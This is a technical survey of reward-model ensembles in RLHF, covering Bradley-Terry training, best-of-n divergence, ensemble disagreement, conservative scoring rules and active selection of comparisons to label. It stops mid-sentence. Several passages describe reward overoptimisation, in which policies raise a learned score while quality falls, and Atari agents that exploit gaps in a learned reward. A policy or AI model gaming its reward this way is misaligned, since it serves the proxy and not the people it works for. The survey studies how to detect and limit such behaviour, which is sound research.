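# Reward-model ensembles as uncertainty signals: disagreement, conservative scoring and statistical limits

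## Reward models, ensembles and how their disagreement is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of language models train it on human comparisons. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes that response's score above the other's. Developers then use the scores in place of human judgments, either to rank responses that nobody has read or as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model until its outputs score well.

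A reward model makes mistakes, and a single score does not show where. Researchers can look for them by training several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measuring how far their scores differ. The closer the scores for a response, the more likely it is that the training comparisons settled how good that response is. Researchers use this disagreement to choose which responses people should label next, and to lower the scores of responses on which the members disagree before optimising against those scores. Both uses depend on which of the members' outputs are compared, and the standard training method does not fully determine those outputs.

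### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models begin as language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a model already tuned to summarise Reddit posts, added a randomly initialised layer that outputs one number, and trained the model on human choices between pairs of summaries. Such choices are noisy (the project's researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons), so the training needs a model of choice that includes randomness.

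The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference is therefore a log odds. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

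over the labelled pairs, where y⁺ is the response the person chose. A pair in the right order with a margin of 3 adds only 0.05 to this loss. The same margin in the wrong order adds 3.05.

The number of comparison pairs can overstate the evidence behind a reward model, because many pairs from the same prompt share a response. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its InstructGPT paper, OpenAI asked people to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

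### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the language model untouched. In best-of-n sampling one draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept responses still follow a different distribution from the original ones, and researchers measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the new distribution's responses, of the log of how much likelier each has become. The standard expression is

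KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The expression above follows from a short calculation that assumes no two responses tie. Let u be the share of the original model's probability that lies on responses scoring lower than the one selected. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), and integrating n·u^(n−1) log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1 gives the expression. The result grows slowly with n, from 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at 16 draws to 5.9 at 1,000.

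The formula treats responses as continuous, but they are discrete. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it gives an upper bound on the true divergence and can be far too high. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. They also proved that the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is below 0.002. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) likewise finds the discrete and continuous values almost identical in practice, because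 any prompt has so many possible responses. The formula is therefore safe to use for paragraphs of text, but it can greatly overstate the divergence for yes-or-no answers.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Here the trained model (the policy, π) receives the score minus a charge for moving away from its starting point π₀:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

The penalty is called a KL penalty because its average over the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The optimal policy under this objective is π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, so the score r(x, y) dominates when β is small.

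### Overoptimisation

With enough optimisation, either method keeps raising the score while the responses get worse. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

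Human labels are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed d(a − b·d), where a and b are fitted constants. That curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Under reinforcement learning the fit was d(a − b·log d). They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held up when they tested it at n = 60,000. Gold scores still come from a model rather than from people, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reflects this by defining overoptimisation as measurable degradation under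 a stronger evaluation signal, one tractable form of a broader problem.

Part of the mechanism is selection. Suppose a proxy score equals the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normal with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average true quality is s·Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). If noise accounts for half the variance, then on average half of any apparent gain is noise. This effect alone can slow the rise in true quality but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues observed falls, so they concluded that either the noise does not fit these assumptions or another kind of failure is at work.

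The KL penalty is a crude defence. In the same experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty does not directly address the reward model's errors, and that the policy should move when the improvement is real. An ensemble can provide a penalty that varies by response, large where the scores look doubtful and small elsewhere.

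### Making the members differ

Training the same network twice on the same data with the same random numbers yields the same scores, so an ensemble needs some source of variety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked on Atari games and simulated robots and used the bootstrap. They trained each member on as many comparisons as the dataset held, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) flipped a coin for each member to give every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, and initialized each member's final layer with a different random seed.

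Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, varied only the seed between ensemble members. All members, usually five, saw the same data, because giving them less tends to make each one worse. The seed set only the starting weights of the score layer and the order of the examples. In all these language-model ensembles, the members share a single network pretrained on general text. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, with a different seed for each. They could then compare finetune ensembles, whose members differ only in the seed of preference training, with pretrain ensembles, whose members already differ in the seed of pretraining.

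Pretraining five times takes a lot of compute, and much recent work avoids it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes ensembles that share one frozen language model and differ only in a small scoring network on top. An extra term in the loss keeps each scoring network near its own random starting point, because training could otherwise lead them all to the same solution. This approach takes less compute, but every member uses the same internal representation of the text, and a mistake that all members share does not add to their spread.

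### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ensemble members can each make an uncertain prediction about a comparison without disagreeing. If four members each predict a 50% chance that people prefer the first response, they agree that both labels are equally likely. If two predict 95% and two predict 5%, the average is still 50%, but the predictions are incompatible, and labels could show which is right.

The coin-flip kind is aleatoric uncertainty: randomness in the labels that no amount of further labelling removes. The second kind is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. With p_m for member m's predicted probability and p̄ for the average over M members, the variance of the label splits exactly:

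p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)² + (1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m).

The first term on the right is the disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. The second term estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The two terms are 0 and 0.25 in the first case above, and 0.2025 and 0.0475 in the second. The first term is more useful for choosing which comparisons to label, because a label adds little information when the preference itself is random.

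*RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that each response has a single fixed true reward and that randomness enters only when a person turns rewards into a choice. Any uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic. Some other work lets the reward itself vary randomly, and the spread of an ordinary ensemble's scores doesn't directly measure that variation. Even under the common assumption, how well the spread estimates epistemic uncertainty depends on how well the ensemble's members represent the reward models consistent with the data. Five training runs from one pretrained network may represent rather few of those models.

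### Scores, differences and probabilities

Disagreement can be measured as the spread, across ensemble members, of any of three quantities: the raw score r(x, y) of one response, the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) between the scores of two responses, or the preference probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). These measures can rank the same cases differently. Two members that put the difference at 4 and 8 are 4 apart, but their probabilities are close, at 98.2% and 99.97%. Two members that put it at −0.5 and +0.5 are only 1 apart, but their probabilities are 38% and 62%, and they disagree about which response is better.

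Christiano et al. and Gleave and Irving measured disagreement as the variance of predicted preferences, which suits choosing which pair to show a person. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. used raw scores because optimisation requires a score for each individual response.

Raw scores have a defect that the other two quantities lack. The Bradley-Terry likelihood contains only differences between responses to the same prompt. Take any reward model and add a constant C(x), which may depend on the prompt but not on the response:

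[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The predicted probabilities and the likelihood stay the same, so the data cannot determine C(x). Each member ends training with a value that depends on its seed.

For a single reward model this is harmless. Best-of-n compares responses to one prompt, so the constant cancels. In the closed-form policy above it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β), which the rescaling removes. An ensemble loses this protection as soon as one looks at the spread. If member m carries its own constant C_m(x), the variance of the scores on a response becomes

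Var(r_m) + Var(C_m) + 2 Cov(r_m, C_m).

The middle term increases the spread of scores for every response to that prompt, and the last term can change which response the members appear to disagree about more. The constants also distort minimums and medians. For example, a member with a low constant will tend to supply the minimum whatever the response.

Developers do often recentre reward models, but with one number for the whole model. OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT reward model so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, and Gao and colleagues did the same with the starting policy's responses. One number cannot correct an offset that changes from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues proposed a penalty during training instead. In a loss to be minimised, it adds

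η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

for each pair, with η small. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign beside a likelihood to be maximised, where it should carry a minus; *RewardUQ* has it inside a minimised loss, where plus is right.) For a single pair, the constant that minimises the penalty makes the two scores sum to zero and leaves their difference alone, so a pair that differs by 2 settles at +1 and −1. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked, and warns that without it the standard deviations can come out large for no good reason. The penalty acts on training pairs only. On new prompts the offsets stay small to the extent that the network generalises, and two new responses can both score well above zero.

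### One example under five rules

To act on disagreement one has to fold the members' scores into a single number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the general idea as pessimism, a lower effective reward wherever the reward model is uncertain, and there are several ways to carry it out. Suppose five members, trained with the centring penalty, score two responses to the same prompt:

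| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Response B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Four members score B well above A, while member 3 scores it far below. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.26 for A and 8.18 for B. Dividing these sums by 4 and taking the square root gives sample standard deviations of 0.25 and 1.43. Dividing them by 5 gives population variances of 0.052 and 1.636.

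| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.10 | 3.00 | B |
| Median | 2.10 | 3.50 | B |
| Minimum (worst-case optimisation) | 1.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean minus 1 sample standard deviation | 1.85 | 1.57 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × population variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation) | 2.07 | 2.18 | B |

The mean offers little protection if one member greatly overrates a response. Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum protects against this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The drawback is that the lowest score alone determines the result. Which is better for B depends on whether member 3's low score reflects a real flaw or an error, and we can't tell from the five scores.

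The last two rules also depend on their multipliers. The winner changes from B to A at c ≈ 0.77 when c multiplies the standard deviation, and at λ ≈ 0.57 when λ multiplies the variance. The table uses λ = 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n and is just low enough for B to win. If the variance is computed by dividing by 4 instead of 5, the same λ gives A 2.07 and B 1.98, so A wins. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a λ tuned on one scale gives a different relative penalty on another.

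The members' reward differences, B minus A, are 1.9, 1.7, −1.9, 1.9 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.9 and a sample standard deviation of 1.62. The differences correspond to probabilities of 87%, 85%, 13%, 87% and 71% that people prefer B. Disagreement between members accounts for 0.08 of the total label variance of 0.22, and the rest is the label noise the members predict.

Adding 3 to both of member 3's scores undoes the centring for that member. None of those differences or probabilities changes, and the mean still favours B by 0.9. But A's scores become 2.1, 1.8, 5.4, 1.9 and 2.3, and B's become 4.0, 3.5, 3.5, 3.8 and 3.2. The minimum now favours B by 3.2 to 1.8, and the mean minus one standard deviation favours B by 3.29 to 1.18. The members now appear to disagree more about A than about B, but only because of a constant that comparisons cannot determine.

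## Choosing comparisons to label in games, simulated robots and text summaries

Such constants cancel in the predicted preferences, so they cause no problems when researchers use disagreement to choose which pairs people label next. It is less clear that the pairs members disagree on are the ones worth paying to label. A developer may have a hundred thousand unlabelled pairs but money to label only a few thousand, so a rule that found the useful pairs would save a lot of work.

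### Query by committee

Using disagreement to choose what to label predates reward models. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training a committee of learners on the same data and requesting a label for the input on which they disagree most. In the two toy problems they analysed, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels, whereas with randomly chosen inputs it fell much more slowly, as an inverse power of that number.

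Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, give a simple example. A hidden threshold lies between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely. Inputs at or above it are labeled 1, and the rest are labeled 0. After a few labels, the threshold must lie in the gap between the largest input labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1. Another label outside that gap adds no information, but labeling the midpoint halves the gap whatever the answer. Ten midpoint labels shrink it by a factor of about 1,000. With n random labels, the expected error falls only in proportion to 1/n.

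Most learners have no obvious midpoint, but a committee can still find inputs whose labels are in doubt. Freund and colleagues analysed a committee of two, which works as follows:

1. Draw an unlabelled input at random.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from all those that fit the labels so far (in the example, two thresholds inside the gap).
3. If the two predict the same label, discard the input.
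4. If they differ, get the true label and drop every hypothesis that contradicts it.

The procedure stops after a long enough run of discards. This is safe here because the chance that the two members disagree about a random input equals, on average, the chance that a given member is wrong about it. The true threshold is a random draw from the gap, just as the members are, so both chances average L/3. This equality requires that the labels contain no noise and that the members are fair draws from everything the data allow. Human preference labels are noisy, and five neural networks trained from the same starting point probably aren't fair draws, in which case they can agree on a wrong answer.

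Freund and colleagues also showed that a query can be as informative as possible and still barely improve accuracy. Suppose there are two hidden thresholds, each governing half of the inputs. For either threshold, labeling the midpoint of the gap in which it could lie gives a full bit of information. If ten labels all go to the first threshold, its gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.001, but the other gap stays at 1 and the average error stays at about 1/6. Five labels for each threshold would reduce the error to about 0.01. Query by committee avoids this problem because it filters randomly drawn inputs. Once the first gap is small, two random committee members rarely disagree on inputs from that half, so most queries come from the other half.

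### Variance and mutual information

For preference data the simplest acquisition rule picks the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities p_m have the largest variance around their average p̄. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived another rule from information theory. Write θ for the parameters of the reward model, D for the labels so far and H for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The best next comparison is the one whose label y should reduce the uncertainty about θ the most:

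H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, D].

Computing this directly is hopeless for a large neural network. It needs the entropy of a distribution over millions of parameters, and an updated model for every candidate pair and every possible answer. But the expression is the mutual information between θ and y, which is symmetric, so one can swap their roles:

H[y | D] − E_θ H[y | θ].

Every entropy now concerns a single yes-or-no label. With an ensemble standing in for the distribution over θ, the rule becomes

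I = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(p_m), with h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. It takes M predictions per candidate and no retraining. Four pairs show how it behaves:

| Members' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
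| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.160 |
| Half 0.4, half 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Half 0.01, half 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

The average prediction is 0.5 both for the pair on which all members predict 0.5 and for the pair on which half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the comparison whose average prediction is closest to 0.5, therefore ranks the two pairs equally. If the person prefers the first item, the label gives no reason to trust one member over another when all of them predicted 0.5. When they split, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the members that predicted 0.9 from 50% to 90%. The uncertainty about which half is right drops from 1 bit to 0.47, and the difference is the 0.53 bits in the table.

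Houlsby and colleagues report that in classification, choosing by entropy alone, without the second term, can lead to repeated queries close to the decision boundary or in regions where the labels are very noisy.

The variance and the mutual information can also rank pairs differently. The 0.4/0.6 split has slightly more variance than the 0.01/0.19 split but much less mutual information, because an unexpected label is stronger evidence about which half of the ensemble is right when the predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1. If the person prefers the first item, the odds between the two halves shift by a factor of 19 for the 0.01/0.19 split and by only 1.5 for the 0.4/0.6 split.

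Both formulas score one comparison at a time. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that the mutual-information rule originally assumed retraining after every label, which takes too long with deep networks, so people usually label a batch of the top-scoring comparisons instead. Adding up individual scores ignores the overlap between comparisons. If the pool holds ten near-copies of one informative pair, all ten score high, even though labeling the first might provide most of the information the other nine would.

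### Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues brought disagreement-based selection to deep reinforcement learning. Their agents had no access to the game score or the task's reward. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each and marked the better clip. A reward model learned from those choices while the agent trained on the model's predicted rewards, and the agent's new behaviour supplied new clips.

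"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" usually used an ensemble of three reward models. For each pair of clips shown to a person, it drew ten candidate pairs, had every model predict which clip the person would prefer, and kept the pairs with the highest variance across those predictions. The models were small networks trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained network in common. They had two layers of 64 units for the robots and a few convolutional layers for Atari.

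To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team removed them one at a time. They used simulated labels that always favoured the clip with more true reward (or marked a tie), 700 per run for the robots and 5,500 for Atari. Two of these ablations bear on ensembles:

- **Random queries** kept the ensemble but picked pairs at random. Comparing this with the full method isolates the effect of choosing by disagreement.
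- **No ensemble** trained a single predictor, also on randomly picked pairs. Comparing this with random queries isolates the effect of averaging several predictors.

Comparing the single predictor with the full method would mix the two effects.

Choosing by variance helped in some tasks and performed worse than random choice in others. Gleave and Irving later summarised the paper as showing better sample efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks. Noisy labels can't explain the failures, because the simulated labels contained no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues called the variance a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information. With only three ensemble members, the variance is a rough estimate. It also doesn't reflect whether the agent will ever need the answer, as in the example with two thresholds. Two predictors may disagree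 sharply about a strange clip that a competent agent would never produce again.

The timing of clip collection also mattered. In another ablation, the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents did poorly. The learned reward captured only part of the true reward, and agents exploited what it missed. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced volleys that went on indefinitely. An acquisition rule can only choose among the clips it is given, and early clips did not show the behaviour that later training would produce.

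The possible savings were small in any case. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for an Atari run. A rule that halved the number of labels would have saved about $18.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Labels for text take much longer to produce. Gleave and Irving estimated that labeling 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. They therefore tested whether the ensemble method would also work for language models.

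They started from a language model with 417 million parameters and finetuned each member on human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, with the coin-flip weights of 2 or 0 to make the members differ. The pool held 92,858 comparisons with the labels hidden. At every step they drew 16 comparisons at random, picked one with an acquisition rule and revealed its label, until they had 4,096 labels. They compared four ways of picking:

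- at random
- uncertainty sampling
- the variance of the members' predicted probabilities
- Thompson sampling, which picks one member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward

Over five seeds, none of the three active rules did significantly better than random choice. This was also true after 1,024 labels and on a separate set of comparisons between news summaries.

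This could have happened because the disagreement was a poor signal, because the rules used a good signal badly, or because no comparison in the pool was much more useful than any other. To test the first explanation, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability that a person would choose each option in a comparison, which human labels don't provide. They therefore trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an oracle, treating its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. For each comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and checked whether errors were larger where the members disagreed more.

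Disagreement between ensemble members was only weakly correlated with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value found, which accounts for about 13% of the variance. The ensemble's average prediction was still well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred that summary about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore estimate the overall uncertainty of a choice correctly but give little indication of how much of that uncertainty more labels would remove.

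### Why random choice was hard to beat

Gleave and Irving mainly suspected that the members were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained network and changed little during finetuning. Staying close to that network lets finetuning work with few labels, but it may also keep the members alike. Using the bootstrap to make the members differ more barely helped, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Adding members helped somewhat, and Gleave and Irving speculated that thousands might be enough. They also proposed pretraining several language models separately, which Eisenstein and colleagues later did.

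Even a correlation of 0.25 should have made the selected comparisons noticeably harder than random ones, assuming that disagreement and error follow a joint normal distribution on a suitable scale. Under that assumption, picking the highest of 16 by a perfect signal would select comparisons with errors averaging 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Picking by disagreement would give about 0.46 with three ensemble members and about 0.66 with 42. If this selection produced no measurable gain, the weak correlation is probably only part of the explanation, since labelling a comparison that the model gets wrong need not improve its other predictions.

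Label noise is a second possible explanation. People agree much more on some pairs of summaries than on others, and Gleave and Irving argued that this variation was often large enough to obscure epistemic uncertainty. That would explain why uncertainty sampling failed, since it favours pairs on which people are close to evenly split. The variance rule should in principle avoid such pairs, but only to the extent that the ensemble can separate epistemic uncertainty from label noise.

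Noise also limits how much any rule could have gained. A model of the same size trained on the full dataset of 92,858 labels agreed with the human labels on only 61.8% (±3 points) of test comparisons, about 12 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment had to detect any advantage of an acquisition rule within that range, using 4,096 labels and five seeds.

The fixed pool may also have hidden some of the benefit. The rules could select only from existing pairs, and only 16 at a time. Gleave and Irving noted that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative, and developers can easily produce these by sampling a language model again. If the existing pairs were all about equally useful, no rule could have beaten random choice by much. To check this, they suggested that future work pick labels greedily by how much each improves accuracy on held-out data, which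 would give an estimate of the best that selection could do. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the signal was poor or the pool had few pairs that were more useful than the rest.

They thought the choice of rule was less likely to be the cause, because using the variance had worked for Christiano and colleagues. But those robot and game experiments differed from their own in nearly every other respect, with small networks trained from scratch, error-free labels and a supply of clips that changed as the agent learned.

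### Ensembles against subspace inference

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, went back to simulated control tasks with a different way of representing uncertainty. Their method, PreferenceEKF, trains one network and keeps track of which nearby networks also fit the labels. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network on eight labelled comparisons and save its parameters at 200 points along the way.
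2. Find the directions in which the parameters moved most during that training. These span a subspace of 200 dimensions, far fewer than the network has parameters.
3. Keep a normal distribution over positions in the subspace, and update it after every new label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate as measurements arrive. The filter replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate.
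4. Draw 100 networks from this distribution and use their predictions to compute the mutual information for each candidate comparison.

Drawing another network from the distribution costs very little, whereas another ensemble member needs its own training run.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each run started with eight labels and could add 60 more from a pool of 150,000 comparisons. The labels were synthetic, and roughly 5 to 15% were wrong. The ensemble had five members. The other three methods were dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions; the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one trained network; and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling of the last layer only. All five methods used the mutual-information rule. The score was the normalised area under the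 curve of log-likelihood on held-out comparisons, so a method that learns faster scores higher.

| Method | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | +0.12 | <0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | +0.03 | <0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained the most from choosing its queries, so disagreement among its five small networks was informative here, though part of that gain may reflect how much room it had to improve. PreferenceEKF gained only 0.01 from choosing queries, but its active version still beat the active ensemble by 0.05. PreferenceEKF with random queries was therefore about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen queries. With 60 labels, improving how the model learned from each comparison helped more than choosing which comparisons to label.

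The acquisition rule also mattered. With mutual information, the active version of every method at least roughly matched its random version. When Zhou and Biyik switched to disagreement or plain entropy, the active versions of PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC no longer beat random choice. Mutual information did best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy, as the table of four pairs would suggest. But their disagreement rule uses the variance of the predicted label. If each network returns only a yes or a no, predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 count as the same disagreement as predictions of 0.01 and 0.99, so this test may understate how well a rule based on probabilities works.

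Adding members helped the ensemble, as it had in the oracle test. In a scaling experiment with three seeds, an ensemble of 5 gave the held-out labels a geometric mean probability of about 60%, compared with about 73% for an ensemble of 100 and 69% for one of 150. PreferenceEKF reached 80% with only 5 sampled networks. It also finished a run in about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the ensemble's time, mostly because it learns from the newest label alone while the ensemble retrains on all of them. Its results were sensitive to three noise settings that Zhou and Biyik had to tune, which is a real drawback when labels are scarce. They are also unsure whether the approach will work for reward models the size of modern language models.

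Active selection lost its advantage when Zhou and Biyik replaced the synthetic labels with crowd-sourced human ones. No method predicted the human labels well, whether the comparisons were chosen or random. They think this is probably because the labels came from many people with different preferences, which a model of a single annotator can't represent. If so, ensemble members may disagree about a comparison because the annotators do, and a label from one more annotator would not resolve the disagreement. Active selection also failed with human labels in Gleave and Irving's experiments, while its gains in games and control tasks came with simulated labels. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole contrast to the labels, but success with simulated labels is weak evidence that a selection rule will save human work.

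Learning preferences faster did not lead to better behaviour either. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on recorded data using the reward models from each method. The policies performed about equally well regardless of the method and whether it had chosen its comparisons or drawn them at random.

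## Choosing responses to label for large language models

Gleave and Irving, whose acquisition rules did no better than chance, could choose only among pairs of summaries that already existed. A developer with a language model can generate new ones. A hundred responses to one prompt make 4,950 possible pairs, and the developer pays a labeller only for the pairs worth comparing. The developer therefore has to choose which prompts to collect labels for and which two responses to compare for each. In the two main experiments with ensembles, the researchers selected the responses but not the prompts.

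Generating the responses also changes which comparisons are useful. With a fixed pool, the aim was for the reward model to predict preferences across the whole pool. A developer who then uses best-of-n or trains a policy cares mostly about the best responses, because users will see those.

### Double Thompson sampling

Google DeepMind achieved the first large reduction in the number of labels needed for language models. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano, a small language model, write 100 responses to each prompt. Their ensemble had ten members, each a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Every member took Gemini Nano's internal representation of a response as input, and Gemini Nano stayed frozen.

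They chose pairs by a variant of Thompson sampling, one of the rules that Gleave and Irving had tried. In general, one draws a hypothesis at random from those the data support and acts as if it were true, so each option comes up about as often as it is likely to be the best. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) notes that drawing from the exact distribution over reward models is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. A randomly chosen ensemble member can stand in for the draw. Double Thompson sampling picks two responses:

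1. Choose a member at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Choose a member at random again and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If both steps give the same response, repeat step 2. After 30 failed attempts, take the second response at random.

They compared it with infomax, which is the variance rule from the previous section. To see how the two differ, take responses A and B from the five-member example in the first section and add two poor ones:

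| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Response B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Response C | −3 | −5 | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Response D | −5 | −3 | −5 | −3 | −5 |

The variance of the predicted preference is 0.14 for C against D and 0.08 for A against B, so infomax sends C and D to the labeller. Double Thompson sampling almost always sends A and B, because no ensemble member ranks C or D first. Learning which of C and D is worse would help the system little, since both are bad and it will never return either.

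Two further methods used no uncertainty estimates. Passive selection takes two responses at random, and Boltzmann selection favours responses that a single reward model scores highly. The labels came from a simulator, a larger reward model built on Gemini Pro, which drew each label at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. The labels were noisy enough that two draws for the same query agreed only about 62% of the time. To measure progress, the team used each learned reward model to select the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, then computed how often the simulator would prefer that response to a single ordinary one.

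Double Thompson sampling performed best, averaged over five seeds, and matched the result of 30,000 passive labels with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to its collecting information whether or not that information helps find good responses. Boltzmann selection was the best of the methods without uncertainty estimates, but it still needed many more labels than double Thompson sampling.

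Averaging ten networks instead of using one seems unlikely to be the main reason for that last difference, though it could account for some of it. After training on 40,000 labels, both kinds of reward model predicted individual labels about equally well. The ensemble was much better at predicting two labels jointly, which depends on how its members' predictions vary together. One weakness of the experiment is that the same simulator provided both the labels and the evaluation, so a reward model that learned the simulator's mistakes would have scored well.

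### The steps of ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested more rules on a larger scale and also trained policies on the resulting data. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and had 30 open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer each one. Their pipeline processes 64 prompts at a time:

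1. A frozen backbone turns each response into a vector.
2. Twenty heads, small networks of the same size as Dwaracherla and colleagues', each turn the vector into a score.
3. The mean of the 20 scores plus c times their standard deviation gives an upper score, and the mean minus c times the standard deviation gives a lower score.
4. A selection rule uses these scores to choose two of the 30 responses.
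5. A judge labels the pair, and the heads train on the labels collected so far.

The training loss for the heads includes both penalties from the first section. One centres the scores, and the other keeps each head near its random starting point but weakens as labels accumulate. The backbone, Skywork Reward V2 Qwen3 4B, is already a strong reward model, and the label counts exclude any preference data used to train it.

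Several of the rules need an upper and a lower probability that one response beats another. For responses j and k,

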